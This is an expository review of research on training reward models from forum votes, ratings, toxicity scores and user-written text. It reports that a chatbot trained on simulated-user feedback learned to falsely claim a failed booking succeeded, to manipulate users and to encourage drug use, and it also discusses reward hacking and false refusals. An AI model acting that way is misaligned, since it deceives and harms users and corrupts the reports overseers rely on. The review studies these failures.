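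The final tasks had little to do with forums. They included choosing the better of two summaries, picking the most sensible continuation of an event, and making several kinds of ethical judgement. Pretraining still reduced the number of comparisons the models needed. It clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers, the usual measure of a model's size) when they were given 500 comparisons from the target task, and it helped less when they were given 5,000.

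Askell and colleagues also compared two ways of presenting the same votes. In the ranked version, the model learned to score the more popular answer above the less popular one. In the binary version, it compared two copies of one answer, marked "good" and "bad", and learned to prefer the "good" copy if the answer was popular and the "bad" copy if it was unpopular. Binary pretraining gave higher accuracy after fine-tuning, by 5 percentage points on average with 500 comparisons and by 2 points with 5,000. One would expect the ranked version to work better, since reward models are used to rank texts.

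Their explanation is that ranked pretraining teaches the model the forum's order, which fine-tuning then has to undo wherever the target task has a different one, while binary pretraining leaves the model's scores less rigid. To test this, they put 676 symbols in a random order, pretrained models on copies of that order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, and then fine-tuned each model on the original. Models pretrained with more swaps needed more fine-tuning, and with enough swaps, pretraining was worse than no pretraining. Binary pretraining did about as well as ranked pretraining on a moderately scrambled order. The experiment shows that unlearning can produce the pattern they saw, but not that it did, because they never measured how far Stack Exchange's order differs from the order in the target tasks.

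Another result from Askell and colleagues suggests that votes teach models some of the wrong things. Models pretrained only to rank Reddit comments started out ahead, but with more fine-tuning they fell behind models that had skipped this stage. The researchers suspect that the pretrained models had learned trivial features such as length. The problem went away when the models were also trained to imitate the better comment. Imitation alone was hardly better than no pretraining, so the votes did contribute something.

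### Which forum's votes carry over

These tests came after fine-tuning, which can correct many errors. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from the Chinese company Alibaba, also tested vote-trained reward models directly. The researchers sampled two answers to each forum post and marked the one with more net votes (up-votes minus down-votes) as chosen. On Stack Exchange, they counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as an extra vote. They describe no control for how long each answer had been visible.

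The size of the vote margin made little difference to how well the models predicted LMArena votes. A model trained on answers one or two votes apart agreed with 63.1% of those votes, and one trained on answers at least 11 votes apart agreed with 62.5%. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the narrow-margin model did worse, scoring 79.9% against 85.2%. The LMArena result fits Sun and colleagues' argument that random errors in labels matter little when there are enough labels.

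Wang and colleagues compared forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table gives the accuracy of each resulting model and, for reference, of ArmoRM, an existing open reward model. RewardBench and RM-Bench mix chat, reasoning and safety, while RMB consists mostly of GPT-4's judgements, which people then checked. The last column averages five tests with verifiable answers.

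| Training data | LMArena votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Verifiable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 76.7% | 62.1% |
| Its maths forum only | 62.9% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 62.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 66.1% | 57.7% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 77.0% | 60.7% | 59.5% | 59.4% |
| ArmoRM | 60.2% | 89.8% | 75.4% | 72.3% | 64.3% |

On LMArena, reward models trained on Reddit votes score barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while those trained on Stack Exchange votes score slightly higher than ArmoRM. Stack Exchange models score higher than Reddit and Quora models on every test. Reddit models score 8 points higher than Quora models on RewardBench but 5 points lower on LMArena, so it would be a mistake to rank forums by the general quality of their votes.

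The maths result is surprising because most LMArena prompts aren't about maths. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. A narrower interpretation is that people on both the maths forum and LMArena like complete, careful explanations. The results don't show whether a model trained on the maths votes would also predict preferences about humour or tact.

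### Fifteen million pairs

Wang and colleagues then built every pair they could from Stack Exchange, about 15 million, and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They tracked each model's loss on three kinds of test as it trained on more votes.

In the first kind of test, the worse reply had a planted flaw, such as stating a false fact or answering a different question well. All three models improved steadily on these. The second kind had verifiable answers in maths, coding, science and instruction-following. The smallest model never improved on these, the middle one improved a little on two tests but got worse on some of the harder ones, and the largest improved on all six. So votes on Stack Exchange, where people can run the code, do contain information about correctness, but extracting it seems to take a large model.

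The third kind of test was subjective and used LMArena votes, GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness, and HelpSteer2, a set of ratings by trained annotators following guidelines. No model kept improving on any of these as it was trained on more forum votes, and on some the loss rose. The 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Whether style explains the failure

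Wang and colleagues suggest that the subjective tests reward style. Early in training, their model picked the more popular Stack Exchange answer 82% of the time when that answer was longer and 57% of the time when it was shorter. As the model trained on more votes, its accuracy stayed about the same when the popular answer was longer and rose when it was shorter, so it was learning to rely less on length. If LMArena's visitors and GPT-4 favour long, heavily formatted replies, a model that stops favouring them will lose points on those tests even as it gets better at everything else.

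Wang and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 256 chatbot replies at different stages of training. The chosen replies became shorter as training progressed. On Arena Hard, where the AI judge is instructed to value concise answers, the largest model's choices kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge has no such instruction, its choices were best at 0.6 million pairs.

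LMArena voters also make plain mistakes. One prompt asked whether $a+c$ always divides $b+d$ when $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. The voter preferred a "proof" that it does over a reply with a correct counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13). WorldPM scored the reply with the counterexample higher. This example was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

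For a more systematic test, they predicted each subjective label from

$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z$$

where $D$ is the difference between the reward model's two scores and $Z$ holds the differences in length, lists, headings and bold type. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are whatever fits the labels best. If a label depends partly on style, $Z$ accounts for that part, and $D$ only has to explain the rest. With this correction the largest model did beat the middle one on LMArena votes, so style was hiding some of the benefit of size. But more training on votes still brought no improvement.

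The HelpSteer2 results are harder to explain by style. Correcting for style barely changed them, which suggests that HelpSteer2's annotators weren't rewarding style much. Yet forum votes didn't improve predictions there either, and HelpSteer2's labels are the most deliberate of the three.

It seems unlikely that LMArena's subjective labels are too inconsistent for any model to predict better, because the same 7-billion-parameter model reached 65.5% after training on 800,000 pairs from RLHFlow, a public set of preference data, compared with 62.8% after training on the same number from Stack Exchange. Overconfidence can also raise the loss without changing the rankings. For example, a model that ranks 63% of pairs correctly has a loss of 0.66 if its two scores always differ by 0.5 and 0.87 if they always differ by 2. But overconfidence doesn't fully explain the flat curves, because they remained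 even though $\alpha$ rescales the differences, which removes most of this effect.

The better explanation for the HelpSteer2 results is that what votes measure only partly overlaps with what its annotators judged. Wang and colleagues suspect that votes conflict with subjective tests in ways they didn't measure.

Wang and colleagues also report an experiment that seems to show such a conflict directly. They scored the Stack Exchange pairs with an existing reward model, then trained new models only on pairs where it disagreed with the votes. The model trained on the strongest disagreements agreed with just 37.3% of LMArena votes and scored 15.8% on RewardBench, so it had learned roughly the opposite of the usual preferences. They conclude that the disputed votes are genuine preferences and that developers shouldn't discard them as noise.

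But random votes would produce the same reversal. Suppose coin flips decided the winner in 1,000 pairs. A reward model would disagree with about 500 of the flips, and a new model trained on those 500 would learn the reverse of the first model's rankings. The reversal comes from selecting pairs where the model and the votes disagree, so it isn't evidence of what the voters meant.

### What votes add to deliberate comparisons

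Even if votes don't predict subjective judgements well, training a reward model on them first may still help. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models on three sets of preference data, with and without training them on the 15 million votes beforehand. The table gives the style-corrected accuracy in each case.

| Fine-tuning data | LMArena votes | Maths | Code | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
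| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 64.8% → 66.7% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 60.8% → 69.3% | 69.4% → 70.3% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 65.1% → 66.9% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 67.3% → 70.2% | 69.6% → 68.4% |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 68.1% → 68.9% | 79.4% → 83.0% | 72.2% → 73.5% | 60.5% → 60.0% |

The votes helped most on maths and code, and when there was little other data. They made no consistent difference to harmlessness, which is unsurprising for votes on technical questions. Wang and colleagues used reward models of this kind to train a chatbot. It scored 64.5 rather than 56.6 on coding, and 78.1 rather than 73.5 on creative writing, when its reward model was trained on votes first. These tests were the company's own, modelled on Arena Hard, so the gain in writing may partly reflect what AI judges score highly.

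Forum votes are also much less efficient than deliberate comparisons for training a model to predict preferences between chatbots. The 7-billion-parameter model agreed with 62.1% of LMArena votes after training on HelpSteer2's 7,000 comparisons alone, almost as many as after training on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs. The difference in efficiency may not be due entirely to the labels, because chatbots wrote the replies in both HelpSteer2 and LMArena, while people wrote the forum answers.

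### The timing rule and its limits

Unlike WorldPM's pairs, Stanford Human Preferences pairs follow the timing rule described earlier, so the more popular comment counts as the winner only if it hadn't been visible for longer. One line in Stanford's notes on the dataset gives the rule backwards, with the winning comment written no later than the losing one, but the introduction states it correctly and the data follow it. A developer who rebuilt the dataset from the incorrect line would keep the pairs the rule is supposed to remove.

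The rule deals with exposure, but votes are still public, and Stanford warns that people might have voted differently without seeing the current score. It also warns that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one. The dataset draws on up to 50 comments per post, which could form 1,225 pairs with each comment appearing in 49 of them, so a model can easily memorise individual comments. Stanford suggests using at most five pairs from each post, and only those in which the winner's score was at least twice the loser's. On a cooking forum, this smaller training set gave higher accuracy on most of the test data.

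A model trained on all 18 forums correctly predicts 72% to 73% of held-out preferences, with accuracy on individual forums ranging from 65% to 80%. Stanford also reports that a model trained on one forum, such as cooking, does poorly on an unrelated one, such as cars. WorldPM's success with maths votes may not contradict this, because the tests differ. Favouring clear, complete answers might be enough to do well on chatbot replies, while predicting votes on a car forum may require knowing what its members think of a particular engine.

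### Conversation

Microsoft researchers had already compared the two kinds of judgement in 2020. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues trained a set of models called DialogRPT on Reddit comments. They paired replies to the same comment only if they were posted within an hour of each other. Unlike Stanford's rule, this allows the earlier reply to win, though being posted up to an hour sooner can still give it an advantage.

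Gao and colleagues trained one model to predict a reply's net votes, another to predict the number of direct replies it received, and a third to predict the length of the conversation that followed. The vote model picked the more popular of two held-out replies 68.3% of the time. The researchers then showed people 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, with five judges for each pair, and asked which reply they would rather send or receive. A weighted combination of the three models agreed with the judges 62.9% of the time, even though the researchers had fitted the weights to choices of this kind. The weight on direct replies was negative, so people were less likely, other things being equal, to prefer a reply that was predicted to attract many answers.

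Agreement rose to 79.2% when Gao and colleagues multiplied this score by another model's estimate of the probability that a person had written the reply. People wrote all the Reddit replies, so predicting the votes never required a model to detect replies that didn't sound human. Movva and colleagues describe the same limit in their audit. Gao and colleagues don't report how well the human-likeness estimate performed alone, so the votes may have contributed little to the 79.2%.

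### Stories

Votes are a natural way to judge creative writing, since it has no correct answer to check. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write short fiction in response to prompts. They kept stories with at least 10 votes and paired those whose votes differed by at least 25%, using only pairs in which the winner, the story with more votes, was posted later. The winner was the longer story in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length did not predict the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

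Their best reward models predicted 78% of the test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best ready-made AI judge. Small models trained on pairs selected without the timing rule reached only 65%, and those trained with the timing rule but without balancing for length reached 70%, although both training sets were many times larger than the fully filtered one. The test pairs had gone through the same filters, so these results show that a model does better when its training labels follow the same rules as its test labels. They don't show that the filtered labels are closer to what readers like.

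Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. They showed these pairs to 46 people in the US and the UK, with 10 to 13 judging each pair. Readers chose the story the model had ranked best 57% of the time and the one it had ranked worst 41% of the time. Claude did no better than chance.

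The best and worst of 64 stories should have been easy to tell apart, so 57% against 41% is a modest success. Part of the drop from 78% could be because 64 attempts by similar chatbots probably differ less than stories by 64 Reddit users. We can't separate this effect from a difference between votes and readers' taste without knowing how often the readers agreed with one another.

Later tests have used more deliberate labels, but mostly on other reward models. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces *WritingPreferenceBench*, for which trained annotators scored chatbots' creative writing. The developers removed pairs with obvious errors or large differences in length. Reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The best generative reward model, which reasons in words before judging, reached 81.8% in English, but three such models averaged about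 65% across English and Chinese. Two of the score-only models have almost identical English results in all eight genres, which looks like a copying error. These results don't cover LitBench's models, but they show that a reward model can do well on general tests and still judge style and originality poorly.

In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the best of four stories, where guessing would score 25%. The best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%, and their own reward model scored 75.0%. They trained it partly on pairs of stories from a Chinese website, labelled by how many people had read each one. The stories in these pairs had no prompt in common, so GPT-4o wrote one to fit both. Only about 6,000 of the 100,000 training pairs came from readership, so the result is weak evidence of how much those labels helped. For the test labels, four AI models first ranked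 the stories, and people then checked the rankings or replaced them where the models disagreed strongly.

Papers that reuse LitBench can obscure where its labels came from. *UniCreative* (2026) describes them as expert-annotated, although they come from Reddit votes. *EnGRICH* (2026) averages accuracy on LitBench, LMArena writing votes and five other tests with equal weight. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for predicting Reddit votes, and uses a trained reward model to decide which of two chatbots writes better stories. Readers could easily mistake the result for a measure of creativity.

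### What held-out accuracy can't show

A reward model that is accurate on held-out pairs can still be a poor guide for training. Held-out accuracy is an average over ordinary pairs, but best-of-n sampling and training both select for high-scoring replies, so a rare error that gives a bad reply a high score can matter far more than it does in the average.

Suppose one reply in 100 contains an invented quotation, and a reward model scores every such reply above all others but otherwise ranks replies perfectly. Its accuracy on random pairs is about 98%, because only about 2% of pairs contain exactly one of these replies. But best-of-64 sampling would choose a reply with an invented quotation 47% of the time, since that is how often a set of 64 contains at least one. With best-of-256 sampling, the figure is 92%. A reward model with 80% accuracy would be much safer to use if it only misranked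 replies of nearly equal quality.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that more accurate reward models were often worse for training. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on LitBench, where it agreed with 79% of held-out votes, and used its verdicts on human-written stories to train smaller judges. Some of these gave a verdict immediately and others reasoned first. Each small judge was then used to train a policy by choosing between pairs of stories the policy wrote, and the large judge rated the results.

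At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the large judge on human-written stories more often than the judges that answered immediately did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating. The policy trained by the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a policy trained by an ordinary model, with no training as a judge, had reached by that point. Some partly trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than later, more accurate versions of themselves.

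The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The ratings also come from a model trained on Reddit votes, and a short follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues note that the large judge's 79% agreement with votes on human-written stories doesn't establish that it agrees with people about stories written by a trained policy.

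Each substitute also adds its own errors. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the large judge 83.2% of the time, and the large judge agreed with votes 79% of the time. If these disagreements never overlapped, the small judge would agree with votes only about 62% of the time, and that estimate doesn't account for any difference between votes and readers' taste. A developer could learn more by having people compare the policy's highest-scoring outputs with its ordinary ones, and repeating this as the policy changes.

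## Laboratory experiments that train models on such labels

Experiments can directly test how a label collected for another purpose affects a policy by training the policy on that label and judging its outputs by a standard not used in training. The separate standard matters because training nearly always raises the score being optimized, whether or not the outputs improve. A reward model's accuracy in predicting recorded judgements is only indirect evidence of how it will affect a policy.

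### Happy stories from product reviews

The sentiment experiment by Ziegler and colleagues illustrates the difference. Their policy took a short passage from a book and generated the next 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its reward came from the classifier of Amazon reviews described earlier.

They chose this reward because they could calculate it exactly, which let them check how many human judgements their method would need. They simulated a labeler who always picked the continuation with the higher classifier score, and trained a reward model on these choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, a policy trained on the reward model scored nearly as well as one trained on the classifier itself.

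Knowing the reward, they could also work out the best possible policy under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

When the reward is the log odds and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy multiplies each continuation's starting probability by its odds of being positive. A continuation that the classifier rates 99% likely to be positive has odds of 99 to 1, and one rated 90% likely has odds of 9 to 1. If the two were equally likely at the start, the best policy would write the first 11 times as often as the second. The trained policies fell well short of this ideal after 2 million continuations, but longer training closed most of the gap.

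These results are evidence that the optimiser works, but they don't show whether review sentiment is a good target, because the same classifier supplied both the reward and the final score. If the reward and the score had both been the number of commas, the score would have risen in the same way.

Ziegler and colleagues also asked people to pick the most "positive and happy" of four continuations, trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices, and used it to train another policy. On 1,024 new passages, labelers preferred this policy's continuation to that of the policy trained with the review classifier 77% of the time. The review classifier had learned from a different kind of text, and it had learned to predict whether a customer liked a product rather than whether a scene in a novel is happy. The experiment can't show how much each difference contributed to the result.

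The 77% is probably too favourable to the policy trained on people's choices, because the judges came from the same labelling company as the people who made those choices. It also compares two trained policies, so it doesn't show whether the review reward was better than no training at all.

### Toxicity scores as a target

Researchers use sentiment rewards mostly to test methods, but developers use toxicity classifiers in practice. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways of making a model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic: removing web pages that Perspective scored as toxic from its training data, filtering its outputs with another classifier, and using a classifier to steer its internal state as it generated text. The output filter is close to best-of-n sampling, though none of the three methods is reinforcement learning. The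 model generated up to four continuations, and the filter returned the first one with a toxicity score below 0.01, or the least toxic if none passed. Perspective and the filter's classifier had both learned from online comments labelled by annotators.

For harmless prompts, the chance that Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic fell from 44% to 5% with the output filter, and to 1% when Welbl and colleagues added the strictest filter on the training data. Human raters also found less toxicity, so the label, though collected for another purpose, measured something that people care about.

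But Perspective became a less reliable measure of toxicity as the models' scores improved. After strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the continuations with very high toxicity scores to be harmless. Among the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

One would expect this from selecting on an imperfect score. Suppose a classifier flags 100 outputs, of which 80 are toxic and 20 are harmless. If training removes 75 of the toxic ones and 5 of the harmless ones, 15 of the 20 flagged outputs that remain are harmless. A developer who kept training to lower the score would mainly be removing harmless text.

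The strictest training filter left only 22% of the original pages. The resulting model predicted ordinary web text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. Filtering worsened its predictions on every kind of text Welbl and colleagues examined, but more so on sentences about actresses than about actors, on sentences about Hispanic Americans than about European Americans, and on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English.

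That is a loss in the ability to predict such text, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the model writes badly. Human raters saw almost no difference in how comprehensible, grammatical or relevant the detoxified models' continuations were. The reverse can also happen, with a serious harm that barely shows up in the prediction loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter lets through any given text with probability at least $\epsilon$, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens can rise by at most

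$$\frac{-\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

Suppose a filter rejects 99 of every 100 texts about actresses. A model trained on the filtered data would almost never write about actresses, but its loss on a 100-token text about them would rise by at most 0.046 per token. That is about a quarter of the increase that the strictest training filter caused on the least toxic web pages, so a developer who checked only the loss would hardly notice.

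Welbl and colleagues also prompted the models with tweets in the two dialects. The table shows Perspective's estimate of how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, and the average share that human raters called toxic.

| Model | Judge | African American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Perspective | 72% | 59% |
| Strictest training filter | Perspective | 22% | 14% |
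| Unfiltered | People | 11% | 10% |
| Strictest training filter | People | 2% | 4% |

Perspective's toxicity scores differed between the dialects both before and after filtering. The human raters found no clear difference in either case, though with 100 samples for each combination they could have missed a small one. A developer who relied on Perspective might have concluded that the model needed more detoxification on African American English, where filtering had already harmed its predictions most.

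### When the prompt is in another dialect

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, examined the text that detoxified models write. They detoxified GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in four ways, using labels from a public set of online comments. One method continued training on non-toxic comments, two steered the model's choice of words, and the fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

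Xu and colleagues used test sets that paired tweets in African American English with versions in white-aligned English that had the same meaning, so subject matter could not explain a difference in the results. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets from each set, and crowdworkers compared each detoxified model's continuation with one from the original GPT-2.

All four methods reduced toxicity, but they also generally made the writing less fluent or less relevant, and the damage was greater when the prompt was in African American English. With GeDi, one of the steering methods, workers judged the detoxified continuation more relevant half as often for African American English prompts as for white-aligned ones.

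Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The other steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. The original GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on African American English as on white-aligned English. As the researchers increased GeDi's strength, this ratio rose to nearly 400.

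Xu and colleagues blame the labels. Annotators tend to misjudge the dialect as toxic, as Sap and colleagues' experiment showed, and many toxic comments are attacks on minorities, so words such as "Muslim" appear in them unusually often. This explanation is plausible, and it is more likely because all four methods had the problem. But Xu and colleagues didn't test a model detoxified with corrected labels. Adapting GPT-2 to online comments could by itself make it worse at tweets, especially those in a dialect it already handled poorly. They accept that this accounts for some of the general loss of quality. Training on comments chosen at random, regardless of label, would show how much of the loss it explains.

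### Newer detoxification work

More recent experiments do use toxicity scores as a reward for reinforcement learning. *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2024) trained Llama-7B this way and reports that using the score directly was much more effective than turning it into pairwise preferences. But the same classifiers provided both the reward and the test, so the comparison has the same weakness as the Amazon sentiment score.

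*Dr. Post-Training* (2026) uses one hate-speech classifier as the reward and measures toxicity with another, on 500 held-out prompts after every training step. *RL-IF* (2026) uses a separate language model to check fluency. It compares policies at the same level of toxicity, which is sensible because a policy that has changed less can easily look more fluent. Its training method gave a median perplexity of 43.4, against 50.5 for the baseline. Two classifiers trained on similar annotations can still make the same mistake about a dialect, and an average over all prompts could hide a decline that affects only one group of speakers.

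The underlying classifiers still appear to treat identity terms as signals of toxicity. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes this problem in toxicity classifiers. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited web text using four filters that developers use to clean training data and three "guardrails", models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. One guardrail flagged 68.3% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 43.6% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A filter based on a list of slurs flagged a larger share of the sentences that mentioned cisgender people, because its list had no words about transgender people.

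Two linguistics students checked 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure is not an ordinary error rate. An earlier paper, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), also found that filters that reduce harmful content make vulnerable groups less visible in training data.

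It is less clear that this makes today's models worse for those groups. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, found no significant correlation between a slang term's toxicity score and how well a language model predicted text containing the term. Scores from a text quality filter did correlate with how well the model predicted the text, so toxicity filters may be blamed for harm that has other causes. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training changed its style more in response to African American English than the ordinary version did.

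Refusing harmless requests is another possible side effect. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful messages without the hate. The models refused between 3% and 32% of the time, and more often when the message attacked people for their nationality, religion or politics. Toxicity labels may have contributed, but these models had been through many kinds of training, and their refusals alone can't show which kind was responsible.

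### Stars and searches at eBay

Unlike the toxicity labels, the star ratings in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018) were not even a roughly correct training signal. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues tried to use them to improve eBay's translations of product titles from English into Spanish. Shoppers who hovered over a translated title saw the original and five stars, with an instruction to rate the translation. eBay had collected about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars.

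Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the translations again, and their average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). For example, shoppers gave one star to the translated title of a packet of bean seeds, which the annotators rated 4.66 on average. The shoppers may have been rating the beans, the photograph or their last delivery. However, the annotators hardly agreed with one another either, and unreliable ratings can't correlate strongly with anything, so the training results are better evidence that the stars were useless.

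Kreutzer and colleagues started with a translation model that had not been trained on product titles. They scored its translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches one written by a person.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.38 |
| Reward from shoppers' stars | 28.19 |
| The same stars, shuffled at random | 28.19 |
| Imitating eBay's five-star translations | 34.35 |
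| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |
| Imitating all the rated translations | 34.47 |

Training on real stars gave the same result as training on shuffled stars. The training method wasn't the cause, because it raised BLEU to 30.19 in a simulation with accurate feedback, and shuffling that feedback removed the gain. Imitating the five-star translations improved the model, but comparison with the next two rows shows that the stars didn't contribute. The improvement came from training on eBay's existing translations of product titles.

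Another method trained a reward model on the stars and used its predictions for translations that nobody had rated. The method raised the predicted rating, but BLEU stayed at about 28.4 and the translations needed more edits to correct. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the reward model greatly overrated translations with serious faults. In this small example of reward hacking, a developer who tracked only the predicted rating would have thought the translations were steadily improving.

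### A reward built from what shoppers typed

Kreutzer and colleagues did better with search logs. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles back into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, eBay stored it with the original query. The researchers removed cases where the query had probably been mistranslated, which left 164,065 examples, about 15% of the original collection.

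The click served only to select titles that a shopper had found relevant. The reward instead depended on whether the words of the translation appeared in the shopper's query. For example, one shopper searched for *candado bicicleta* (bicycle lock). eBay's translation of one title used *cerradura*, another word for a lock, but the reward would favour *candado* because the shopper had used it.

Using search queries is very different from counting clicks. A click can reflect the price, the photograph or the title's place on the page. The shopper typed the query before seeing any of these, so it is fairly direct evidence of what Spanish speakers call the product, but someone had to understand the task to find that evidence in the logs.

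Kreutzer and colleagues note that a model rewarded only for matching queries would learn to write the query's words and nothing else, so they also trained their model to imitate the stored translations. With both kinds of training, its titles contained 68.1% of the words in shoppers' queries, compared with 63.2% for imitation alone and 46.0% for the starting model.

That first measure is close to the reward. On BLEU, the combination scored 34.52 and imitation alone scored 34.39, so nearly all of the improvement over the starting model again came from seeing product titles. The query reward added a small but statistically significant gain. It had a rather larger effect on the number of edits needed, which fell by about one per 100 words. It also left some errors uncorrected. For a set of make-up brushes, the model learned the right word for brushes but translated "foundation" as *fundación*,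 which means a charitable institution.

### Ratings collected to evaluate summaries

Ratings from an evaluation should be more promising than shoppers' star ratings, because the raters were asked to judge the output itself. Ziegler and colleagues report that Böhm and co-authors (2019) learned a reward from people's evaluations of news summaries and used it to train a summarising model with reinforcement learning.

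The likely weakness of such ratings is that they concern the outputs of earlier systems. Ziegler and colleagues tested something similar in summarising experiments, training one policy with 60,000 judgements of the starting model's summaries and another with the same number collected as the policy changed. On news articles, labelers preferred the second policy's summary 65% of the time. The two approaches did equally well at producing happy continuations of stories, so old ratings may be good enough when the task is simple. Results varied a lot between training runs, and the researchers warn that part of the difference on summaries could be chance.

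Labelers evaluating a model can also reward an unwanted habit, such as the copying mentioned earlier. The policy trained on fresh judgements copied 98% of its sentences from the news article, yet labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. Copying did help with accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 of the policy's summaries, 29 contained only claims that the article supported, compared with 19 of 30 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. But if a developer had wanted summaries in new words, neither the reward nor the labelers' preferences would have revealed the copying.

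### Preferences from what people write

A review or forum post contains an opinion even if nobody has rated it. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) used such text in place of a rating. In one example, a post recommends a cast-iron pan for cooking steak. A language model turns the post into a question a reader might have asked, such as whether to use a grill, a pan or an oven. The policy writes several answers, and a judge model scores them with the post as a reference. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a chosen and a rejected reply, so the policy learns to favour the pan over the grill.

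Tan and colleagues did this with about 60,000 texts and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model using direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. As an independent test, they used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own and the results are corrected for answer length.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
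| Starting model | 17.1% |
| An ordinary set of prompts, no reference text | 26.6% |
| Prompts made from user-written text, with that text as reference | 35.9% |
| The same prompts, no reference text | 31.1% |
| The same prompts, with an unrelated text as reference | 16.7% |

The full method doubled the starting model's win rate, but about three-quarters of that gain remained when the judge couldn't see the text. That portion came from the prompts and the judge's existing preferences, so the writer's opinion added at most the remaining 4.8 points. Giving the judge an unrelated text eliminated the whole improvement, which shows that the judge used its reference.

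Most of these texts probably weren't opinions. They included web pages, Stack Exchange answers, mathematics and computer code. In a smaller test, the quality of the text made little difference, with win rates between 30.6% and 32.2% for better, worse and unfiltered texts. The effect would probably be larger if the model were learning what thoughtful writers prefer. The reference may mainly have helped the judge check facts.

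An experiment with reviews from the book review site Goodreads comes closer to borrowing preferences. On questions about books, the model trained on these reviews beat the one trained on general text in 26% of comparisons, lost in 19% and tied in the rest. GPT-4 Turbo was again the judge, so the test can't show whether readers would prefer the Goodreads model's answers.

The method avoids some problems with votes and stars because it doesn't depend on who saw a post or how many people reacted to it. But it treats one writer's view as the right answer. The person who wrote the steak post prefers a pan, but the post gives no evidence that most readers do. People who write posts about steak may also have stronger opinions about it than people who only cook it.

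### Simulated users who can be fooled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users, which avoided the risk of it encouraging real drug users. Language models played the users, talking to the chatbot and rating its replies good or bad, much as people do with the thumbs buttons in real products. The researchers then trained the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process with the new version.

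In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. The chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip by raising doubts about the weather. In another setting, users described a temptation such as taking drugs and rated encouraging replies highly. The chatbot had almost always behaved well before training, but it started giving harmful encouragement after a few rounds.

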